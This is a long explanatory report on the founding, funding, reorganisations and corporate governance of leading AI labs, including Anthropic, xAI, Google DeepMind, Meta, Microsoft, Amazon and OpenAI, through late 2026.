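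Sources disagree about whether Anthropic had seven founders or eight, depending on whether they count Ben Mann. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, refers to the Amodeis and "our five other co-founders", which makes seven. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, found the explanation in a footnote on page 248. Mann has been part of Anthropic since its founding and is "often referred to as a co-founder", but he does not belong to the company through which the other seven will vote their controlling share. Anthropic's own count has varied. Dario Amodei spoke of seven co-founders in 2024, but the company called Mann a co-founder on 14 October 2026, twelve days before it filed. Eight is a fair count of the people who started the firm, though only seven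 have a founder's legal rights.

The reason for the split is less well documented than the reason for Musk's exit, because the split led to no lawsuit and most of the evidence is what the founders said afterwards. In 2023 they told Vox, for *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, that they wanted to build a company that put safety first from the ground up. OpenAI declined to comment. *שני אחים, עיתונאי ויזם*, a profile of the founders in the Israeli newspaper Globes, says the Amodeis feared that the technology was developing faster than anyone's understanding of its risks. It also cites a talk at Stanford in which Daniela Amodei presented the departure as a chance to build something rather than just an escape.

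Dario Amodei said in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that the dispute at OpenAI was about how to take investment and sell models, and whether the leadership could be trusted to do these things well. He denied the common assumption that Anthropic's founders had objected to Microsoft's money or to selling the models, and said he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. In OpenAI's friendly farewell notice of December 2020, Altman said that the group was planning a project that would probably do less product development and more research.

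The dates, the people and their jobs are well documented. So is the founders' interest in safety before they left OpenAI, where Dario Amodei had led the safety team and Daniela Amodei held the safety post. The evidence for their claim that OpenAI's leaders were not careful enough in 2020 is mainly their own statements. Others suspect they wanted control. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that critics see him as a "doomer" who wants to slow AI, shape it to his liking and shut out competitors. These criticisms concern his conduct several years later, so they are poor evidence of why he left.

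Anthropic's first backers shared the founders' worries. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on the dangers of AI, led a round of $124 million in May 2021. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026) reports that the round's stated purpose was to develop AI systems that people could better understand and control. EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, lists Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, among the other investors. Moskovitz's foundation had also been one of OpenAI's main donors in 2018.

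### xAI: from a new company to a division of SpaceX

When Musk left OpenAI, he said he would build a competitor inside Tesla, but five years later he founded one as a separate company. He incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, with 11 researchers under Igor Babuschkin, a former DeepMind engineer. Thirteen days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk was one of its best-known signatories.

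Musk announced xAI in July. Its stated goal was to understand the true nature of the universe, and he said its AI would be "maximally truth-seeking". He thought making an AI politically correct would be dangerous because it would teach the AI to mislead people, and he cited HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as an example. The first Grok model followed in November. By December xAI had raised about $135 million from outside investors, and a year later its total was above $12 billion.

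Musk then merged xAI twice with other companies he controlled. In March 2025 it combined with X, formerly Twitter, in an exchange of shares. The deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, net of $12 billion of debt, so X's owners received about 29 per cent of the new holding company. In February 2026 SpaceX bought the whole group, again with shares, at $250 billion, more than double the combined $113 billion of the first deal. Musk was on both sides of each deal, so no independent buyer tested either price. Investors valued SpaceX at $1.77 trillion when it listed in June, but that figure covered rockets and satellites as well as Grok.

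xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, which made a richer parent attractive. But xAI then lost its separate identity. After the renamings of July and October 2026, its legal name was SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC and it used SpaceX's standard logo.

### What a founding group needs

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporated | December 2015 | January 2021 | March 2023 |
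| Early money | $133 million in gifts by the end of 2021 | $124 million in one round, May 2021 | About $135 million by December 2023 |
| First in the rankings | June 2020 | March 2024 | February 2025 |
| Time taken | 4 years 6 months | 3 years 2 months | 1 year 11 months |

The early sums are close, though OpenAI's had to last for years and xAI's was only a first instalment. The time to reach first place fell by more than half. OpenAI had to discover that scale worked, while Anthropic and xAI could build on its published results and raise money from investors who had seen ChatGPT or at least GPT-3. xAI may also have saved time through distillation, which here means training Grok on the answers of OpenAI's models. Musk testified in April 2026 that xAI had "partly" done this.

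All three groups had research records that investors and recruits could check. Anthropic's was the most directly relevant. Its prospectus credits Brown with running the engineering of GPT-3, and credits him and Dario Amodei with inventing training from human feedback, according to the Greek news site iefimerida's *Πόσο πλούσιοι θα γίνουν οι 7 συνιδρυτές της Anthropic*. Developers have used that method, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, to turn text predictors into assistants. The other two groups had more general achievements. Durk Kingma, a founding member of OpenAI, and Jimmy Ba, a founder of xAI, had together devised Adam, a widely used procedure for adjusting a network's weights. Few people had such records, and the labs repeatedly recruited from among them.

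An early backer can affect a lab as much by later withholding money as by giving it. In Brockman's notes of 2017, Musk complains that he had supplied 70 per cent of OpenAI's cash when he had expected to be one donor among many. Because OpenAI had relied on him so heavily, his decision to stop paying was a serious threat. Anthropic's first round had several investors, and its founders kept their own plan for the company. Musk was both backer and owner of xAI, so he had nobody to fight over control with, but the lab's independence lasted only as long as he wanted it to.

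The founders also needed a reason to leave good jobs and enough trust in one another to leave together. Anthropic's founders had unusually deep ties. Globes reports that Daniela Amodei had known Kaplan and Olah for about 15 years, that Brown and McCandlish had shared a flat, and that the Amodeis had managed all the others at OpenAI. xAI had a famous founder in Musk and a great deal of money, but the 11 researchers who started it with him were joining his project. All 11 had left by the end of March 2026, whereas all seven of Anthropic's official founders were still there when it went public.

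### How far the founding purposes survived

OpenAI has kept its aim of benefiting humanity but dropped most of the means it first proposed. In 2015 it said that freedom from financial obligations would help it focus on people's good. It now has shareholders and has filed to sell shares to the public, although the nonprofit still appoints the directors. It also became less open early on, at least partly by choice. In 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as the technology advanced, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". The wording of the founding announcement has changed too. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release on the day, including the hope that AI would be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own page the sentence now ends "as possible".

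Whether Anthropic has kept to its purpose is harder to test, because building powerful models was part of that purpose from the start. The founders believed that they could not study the dangers of advanced models without having some. Financial Express' *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender* (2026) also quotes Dario Amodei's hope that Anthropic's existence would make other labs "become more like us". Growth alone doesn't show that the company abandoned its aim, though it now clearly differs from the research-heavy project that Altman described in 2020. A better test is whether Anthropic gives up money or speed for safety.

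Anthropic has sometimes put safety ahead of commercial advantage. It finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back until March 2023, partly to avoid starting a race, which ChatGPT had started by then. In 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Its prospectus gives a different impression. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by thezvi, a commentator who takes the risk of extinction seriously, finds that the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He reads its core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also concludes that it will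 not slow down unless the whole industry does. A prospectus is written for investors, so it may understate a company's scruples, but it also lists what management thinks the company must do to survive.

xAI's purpose has lasted least well. It began as a public benefit corporation and had dropped that status by May 2024. In July 2025, days after Musk announced an improvement meant to correct answers he found too liberal, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on X. It is difficult to call a model truth-seeking when its owner adjusts it towards his own politics, whatever one thinks of the answers he was trying to fix. Musk's older aim, a lab that could hold its own against Google, did better for a while. Grok led a major ranking twice in 2025, but by late 2026 SpaceX was renting computing power to Google.

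## Building a lab inside a large company: Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon never needed outside investors to fund an AI lab. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, each already had large profits, its own data centres and a huge customer base. Only Google has turned these advantages into a lead in model rankings, and it did so after smaller firms had overtaken it.

### What the parent gives and what it takes

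A parent company's money matters most when a model is late or poor. Google had a bad summer in 2026, but it could keep training the next model without raising money for it. It could also reach the public with models that were not the best. The Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users that August, according to staff memos from Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of its lab (*The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Google also designs its own AI chips and trained the first Gemini models on them. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, says that winning on models is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do very well without being at the frontier.

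But the parent company also has a business to protect. Much of Google's advertising appears beside search results, and a chatbot that answers a question outright gives people less reason to click on anything. A wrong answer embarrasses a famous company more than a start-up, so it has a reason to release models slowly. Large firms also tend to end up with several research teams competing for the same chips. A chief executive who funds a lab can reorganise it whenever the results disappoint, as Google and Meta have both done more than once.

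### Google: two labs until 2023

Google started its Brain lab in 2011. DeepMind was a London start-up that Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010 to build general-purpose AI, starting with programs that learned to play video games. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million, and DeepMind's executives spent years seeking more independence from Google. The two labs ran side by side for nine years. Brain researchers helped invent the transformer. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016, and by 2020 its AlphaFold could predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments.

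The arrangement suited science better than the race that GPT-3 started. Each lab trained its own large language models with the same company's money. Google's own researchers built LaMDA, a conversational model demonstrated in May 2021, and then PaLM. DeepMind built Gopher and Chinchilla. None of these became a publicly available chatbot before ChatGPT's release. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot he had helped build. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose.

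Google's management had already declared a "code red" when the company announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a small version of LaMDA, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement showed Bard crediting the James Webb telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Alphabet then lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Bard opened to the public in March and moved to a stronger model, PaLM 2, in May.

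Google merged Brain and DeepMind on 20 April 2023. Pichai and Hassabis wrote in *Google DeepMind* (2023) that combining the talent in one team with Google's computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Hassabis became chief executive of the merged lab, and his message to staff in the same publication also stressed the need for faster work and simpler decisions. Dean became Google's chief scientist, and his first task was to lead work on a series of models that could handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I*, described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind.

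Dean's project became Gemini, Latin for "twins" and partly a reference to the two labs. The merger took longer than the announcement suggested because other model-building teams stayed in a separate division, Google Research. A year later Pichai moved them into DeepMind, as he explained in Google's *Building for our AI future*, and the Gemini app team followed that October. Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023 and the largest, Ultra, in February 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Google its first sustained lead on Arena in late March 2025, 23 months after Google announced the merger.

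### Why Hassabis became chairman

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet. Google did not appoint another chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Dean left the company the same day to start Discovery Loop, a firm that aims to automate research and has Alphabet as a founding investor. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Alphabet's shares fell by about 5 per cent.

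In their memos, Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as a choice about how Hassabis should spend his time. Pichai wrote that Hassabis was already giving much of it to people outside the company, and that the two had long discussed a role that would let him concentrate on AGI. Hassabis told staff that AGI felt close and that he wanted time to think about the big picture. He also planned to do more at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

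Three current DeepMind employees and one former employee gave Nolan a less flattering account. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed target dates in June and mid-July. The engineers blamed a decision from the summer of 2025, when Google gave coding too little priority while it was protecting its search traffic and competing with OpenAI on chat. Shazeer, who had returned to Google in 2024 and become a co-leader of Gemini, left for OpenAI in June 2026, and the AlphaFold researcher John Jumper left for Anthropic the same week. One engineer said that Google's usual response to a failing project was "a huge reorg". Another said they had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini part of the office. Google replied that he was often in the London office and denied that power was moving to its California headquarters.

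The dates suggest a gradual handover that the bad year may have sped up. In June 2025 Pichai had already made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect, giving him a direct line to Pichai and moving him from London to California, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro was at the top of Arena that month, so the shift did not begin as a punishment for late models. Peers, in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, argues that Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day. Hassabis's own memo supports this, since he wrote that the Gemini models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while". Hassabis therefore seems to have given up a title after most of the work had passed to someone else. The claim that the delays forced him out rests on a few anonymous employees, though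 it would explain why Google acted that August. Either way, the lab no longer has a chief executive of its own to argue its case with the parent.

Google's models recovered within weeks, but little of the improvement came from the reshuffle. 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) shows that Google was already talking in July about the next generation and its "most ambitious pre-training run yet". Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first only to selected users. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) scored it level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's previous model of that class. Google's models also improved at coding. Gemini 4 Carbon, released in late October, scored 59 on a separate index of coding agents, against 62 for Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) singled out this result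 because Google had long been weak at coding.

The pace of releases then became a nuisance. Google announced Gemini 4 Neon under Kavukcuoglu's name on 18 November, and it replaced Argon in the Gemini app seven weeks after Argon's first release. Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026) notes that the change was jarring for people who had built their work around Argon.

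### Meta: from open research to a closed team

Facebook, as Meta was then called, founded its research group FAIR in December 2013 under Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and a pioneer of neural networks. FAIR worked much like a university department, and its researchers published widely. In 2017 they released PyTorch, free software for building neural networks that OpenAI later adopted as its standard. In November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta withdrew Galactica, its language model for scientific writing, after three days on the web because it produced false and racist text.

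FAIR's researchers also built the first Llama model, which Meta released in February 2023. That same month Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set up a separate group for generative AI products, which took over Llama and left FAIR to do long-term research. Llama became popular with developers, but Llama 4 disappointed them when it came out in April 2025, and Zuckerberg changed direction again.

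On 30 June 2025 he put all of this work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He hired Alexandr Wang to run it as chief AI officer. Wang had led Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and he came as part of a deal in which Meta bought 49 per cent of that firm. In August Meta split the division into four groups:

- TBD Lab, under Wang himself, builds the large language models.
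- FAIR continues longer-term research.
- Products and Applied Research, under Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, puts models into Meta's apps.
- MSL Infra maintains the computing systems that the others need.

Two months later Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division but spared TBD Lab, which it favoured. The group that had once been Meta's whole AI effort was now one of four in the division.

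LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. He had lost standing at the company and disagreed with its strategy. For years he had argued that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, and that researchers should build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. Meta had just reorganised itself around large language models, so his own programme would have been a sideline there.

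The narrower effort quickly produced a competitive model. Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, placed among the top five on the Intelligence Index, and its successor, Muse Spark 1.3, overtook all of Google's models in early September. By late October Meta had added two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Wonder Full was then nine points behind Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Meta does better on office assignments, with Muse Wonder scoring 1659 to Carbon's 1609 on AA-Briefcase, the test that uses simulated business projects. Meta has not released the weights of these flagship models, although it released a small open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August.

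### Microsoft: a customer that wants to be self-sufficient

Microsoft could sell leading models without building them. It put OpenAI's models into GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, and later into Word, Excel and its other office software. Microsoft's own researchers concentrated on Phi, a family of small models. Relying on OpenAI spared Microsoft the risk of building a flagship model that failed, but it left some of Microsoft's most important new products dependent on a supplier that was also becoming a competitor.

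In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, to run a new division called Microsoft AI. Its first large model, MAI-1-preview, entered Arena's text ranking in August 2025 in 13th place. A new contract that October allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI without OpenAI, and in November Suleyman announced a superintelligence team. He still heads the division, but by August 2026 Ali Farhadi, former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, was leading the team. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, reports that Farhadi described self-sufficiency as a long-term mission.

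The team's biggest step so far is MAI-Base-2, which Microsoft finished pre-training in September 2026 after running 16,000 Nvidia GB200 processors for 38 days. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active at a time. The model is a mixture of experts, which means it sends each token, or piece of text, through only a small part of the network. This lets it store a great deal while using about as much computation per token as a far smaller model. When Microsoft published the results on 15 October, the model had not yet gone through its later training.

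Suleyman told staff that day that Microsoft now had a better pre-trained model than the one underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and had used a quarter of the compute. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute* repeats Business Insider's report of the remarks. If the claim is true, Microsoft must have had better data or methods, because under the 2020 compute formula, cutting the compute to a quarter should raise a model's loss by about 7 per cent. But Microsoft ran the comparison privately, and it covered only prediction, not finished assistants. OpenAI had also moved on to GPT-6 Astra a month earlier.

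Microsoft's nearer aim is to spend less on routine work. It has put MAI models into Excel, Outlook and GitHub Copilot. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, told investors in July that one of them, MAI-Code-1-Flash, matched GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at a much lower cost. That is Microsoft's own comparison, but a company with so many users could save a lot of money even if the model were only nearly as good. In November it announced seven more models, which Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) promotes on value for money as well as quality. No MAI model was near the top of the Intelligence Index that month. Microsoft can manage without a leading model of its own for some time, because its licence to OpenAI's technology lasts until 2032.

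### Amazon: Nova beside Claude

Amazon also tried to get a good model in two ways. In 2023 it put Rohit Prasad, the chief scientist for its voice assistant Alexa, in charge of a central AGI group and began investing in Anthropic. Prasad's group launched the Nova models in December 2024, and Amazon has competed mainly on their price and speed. It sells them through its cloud service Bedrock, which also offers Anthropic's Claude. The new version of Alexa uses both Nova and Claude.

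Amazon announced Nova 2 in December 2025. Later that month its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that Prasad would leave, and he combined the AGI group with the teams that design Amazon's chips. Peter DeSantis, a veteran of the cloud business, now runs the combined organisation. Having one manager for chips and models should help Amazon design each around the other. Nova has never led a major ranking, but Amazon has less reason than Google or Meta to be alarmed, because when a Bedrock customer chooses Claude over Nova, Amazon still earns money from the sale and from its stake in Anthropic.

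### How long a reorganisation takes to pay off

| Firm | Reorganisation | Model that followed | Time taken | Standing at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Brain and DeepMind merge, April 2023 | Gemini Ultra, February 2024 | 9½ months | 2.7 points behind GPT-4 on the MMLU exam |
| Meta | Superintelligence Labs, June 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 9 months | Top five on the Intelligence Index |
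| Google | Kavukcuoglu takes over, August 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | 8 weeks | Level with GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index |
| Microsoft | Superintelligence team, November 2025 | MAI-Base-2, October 2026 (pre-training only) | 11 months | Ahead of open-weight models in Microsoft's own tests |
| Amazon | AGI group, 2023 | Nova, December 2024 | More than a year | Behind the leaders |

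Google in 2023 and Meta in 2025 each took about nine months to go from a new organisation to a model comparable to the best. Computing accounts for only part of that time. Microsoft pre-trained a very large model in 38 days, but a new team also has to gather data, test its methods on smaller models and do the later training. Argon's release eight weeks after the reshuffle of August 2026 is therefore little evidence of the reshuffle's effects, because Google must have started the model under the old management.

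Reaching first place takes longer than becoming competitive. Google needed 23 months from the merger to Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead. xAI took just as long from its incorporation to Grok 3's lead, although it started with a dozen people while Google had two of the world's best labs and its own chips. Even though xAI could learn from its predecessors, this suggests that a rich parent company does little to speed up a lab's first rise to the top. The parent is more useful after a lab falls behind, when an independent lab might struggle to pay for another attempt. By the end of November 2026, Meta's new division had run for 17 months without taking first place. At the same point after its merger, Google had topped the user votes only occasionally, with trial models.

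## Deciding who controls the lab

Google's chief executive can reorganise DeepMind because Google owns it. An independent lab starts without such an owner, but it has to sell shares to pay for chips and researchers. In an ordinary company each share carries a vote, the shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Investors with more than half the votes can therefore replace leaders who put a social purpose ahead of returns. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to raise money from investors without giving them that power.

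Registering as a public benefit corporation is the simplest protection. Directors of such a company may turn down a profitable deal for the sake of its stated purpose, and shareholders can't object merely because it cost them money. But in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are registered, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance between profit and purpose, and a majority of the votes can normally end the company's public benefit status. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* similarly objects that the law permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answer to the public.

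xAI gave up the status easily. By May 2024 it was an ordinary company, at a time when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose.

### OpenAI's capped profits

OpenAI first addressed this question in March 2019 by putting a company that could take investment under the control of its nonprofit. The nonprofit's board governed both, and investors elected none of its members. OpenAI also capped investors' returns. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

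OpenAI's investors and employees had to accept in writing that the mission came before their returns. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where their interests conflicted with the mission. OpenAI paid its staff partly in stakes with capped returns, like those investors held, which gave employees a reason to care about the company's value.

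### The removal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Altman and Brockman ran the company. The other four were Sutskever, its chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who worked at a policy research centre; and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. The bylaws let a majority remove any director by written consent, without warning. On 17 November these four dismissed Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, the largest investor, had almost no notice.

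The legal structure worked as designed, since no investor could vote to stop the directors. Investors and staff fought the decision by other means. Thrive Capital and other investment firms pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft offered him and Brockman jobs running a new research team. By 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed too, and apologised for his part in the dismissal. Many of the staff had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned share purchase, led by Thrive, that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The directors could not make the staff work for a new chief executive, and Altman was back on 22 November.

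The directors won some concessions. D'Angelo kept his seat, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at first, and Altman agreed to an inquiry by outside lawyers, which ended in March 2024. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), the lawyers attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. They also concluded that his conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board.

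Toner gave her own account that May, saying Altman had kept information from the board, including the plan to release ChatGPT, and had inaccurately described the company's few formal safety processes. If she is right, trust and safety are hard to separate, because directors cannot oversee safety if they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them. OpenAI published a summary of the inquiry but no full report, so outsiders cannot check which account fits the evidence better.

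### From capped profits to ordinary shares

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The corporation would run OpenAI in place of the nonprofit, which would own part of it and spend the proceeds on charitable work in areas such as health and education. OpenAI argued that it needed far more money than it had expected and that investors wanted conventional shares.

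Musk asked a court to block the plan, and in February 2025 his consortium offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which OpenAI refused. In April a group that included former employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the conversion. They argued that control over the company was itself a charitable asset, and that no payment could replace it if the technology turned out to be as powerful as OpenAI expected. The attorneys general had power over the conversion because state law makes them responsible for ensuring that charities use their assets for their stated purposes. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May that the nonprofit would stay in control.

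OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the new company, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors 47 per cent. OpenAI has sold more shares since then, which normally reduces earlier holders' percentages. Stokel-Walker still gave the Foundation's stake as 26 per cent in November 2026, however. The Foundation still chooses the company's directors, so its control does not depend on the size of its stake.

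The change removed the profit caps. The Foundation had been due to receive everything above them, which would have mattered most if OpenAI had built AGI and earned trillions. It now has a 26 per cent stake and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. If OpenAI's profits are more modest, the Foundation is probably better off under the new terms, because profits might never have reached the caps.

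The attorneys general also obtained conditions. OpenAI's memorandum with California lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that such directors would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly dealt with this overlap. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a director of the Foundation only, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

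### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his contribution to OpenAI at $38 million. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by turning an organisation he funded as a charity towards private profit, and of enriching themselves unjustly. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

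The early emails and Brockman's journal contained evidence that each side could use. OpenAI also argued in its defence that Musk had acted with "unclean hands" by trying to hire away its employees for a competing AI business.

The jury decided none of this because it found that Musk had sued too late. Its nine members reached that unanimous verdict on 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the limit was three years. Musk filed the case in August 2024, and OpenAI had announced its capped-profit company in March 2019. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the finding also made it unnecessary to consider Microsoft's part or the unclean-hands defence.

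The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding that Musk had sued too late the same day and said she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because whether Musk sued in time was a question of fact, and appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact. The ruling on timing left open whether OpenAI's founders broke a promise to their donors. That question is awkward for any lab that starts as a charity because, according to Law360's account of the claims, founders can be personally liable for a later change of structure if a gift created a trust.

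### Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic took the opposite route, starting as a company with ordinary investors and then adding a body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to represent its purpose. The trust has five seats for trustees, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. It is a "purpose trust", which trustees manage for an aim rather than for the benefit of named people, as in most trusts. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

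The Trust's power comes from a special share, Class T, which elects some of Anthropic's directors. That power grew in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan for the Trust to elect one of five directors, then two, and finally three, as time passed or Anthropic raised set amounts of money. By 2026 the Trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats.

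Anthropic's trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly. It would have to replace the directors it appoints with people willing to dismiss him, who could then outvote the other three. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the company's prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They do receive advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else as one of these.

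The Trust has seldom had its full majority on the board. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, which gave it four of the seven directors, but Jay Kreps resigned in May. His seat was still empty on 7 October, when loops listed the directors. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the casting vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so during those months he and the other two shareholder-chosen directors could have carried an ordinary decision against all the Trust's directors.

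The trustees in October 2026 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was vacant. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the Trust should have, but none of the four is known for work in that field. Christiano, who is, was one of the first trustees and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. thezvi calls the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

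### Counting Anthropic's votes

Anthropic added a second form of protection, this one for its founders, when it went public in November 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the company's five classes of share.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
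| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Suppose shareholders cast 1,000 votes on a proposal that Anthropic publish more about its safety testing. Class F has 501 of the votes and Class A has 499. Each of the seven founders has one vote inside the founders' company, so four of them can decide how it casts all 501. If those four oppose the proposal, it fails even if every Class A share supports it. Selling more Class A shares would not change this, because Class F always has 50.1 per cent of the votes.

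The four need not own much of Anthropic. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's holding at 241 million to 246 million shares, or about 1.7 billion together. Anthropic's charitable fund holds 847 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, so the founders own roughly a tenth and any four of them less than 6 per cent. According to Mint, a founder can sell or give away 98 per cent of those shares and still keep a vote. If all seven did so, four people who together owned about a tenth of one per cent of Anthropic could decide any ordinary matter.

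If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the public Class A votes. For example, if one founder had left, the other six split 3–3, and Class A divided 60 to 40, the 501 Class F votes would also divide 60 to 40, so the public shareholders would decide. While three founders remain, two can form a majority, but Class F disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days.

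Class F shareholders also elect the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. Together, the founders and the Trust can elect the whole board, and public investors normally elect none of it. The founders and the Trust partly check each other, because the founders cannot vote out the Trust's four directors in an ordinary election and the Trust has no vote on general shareholder matters.

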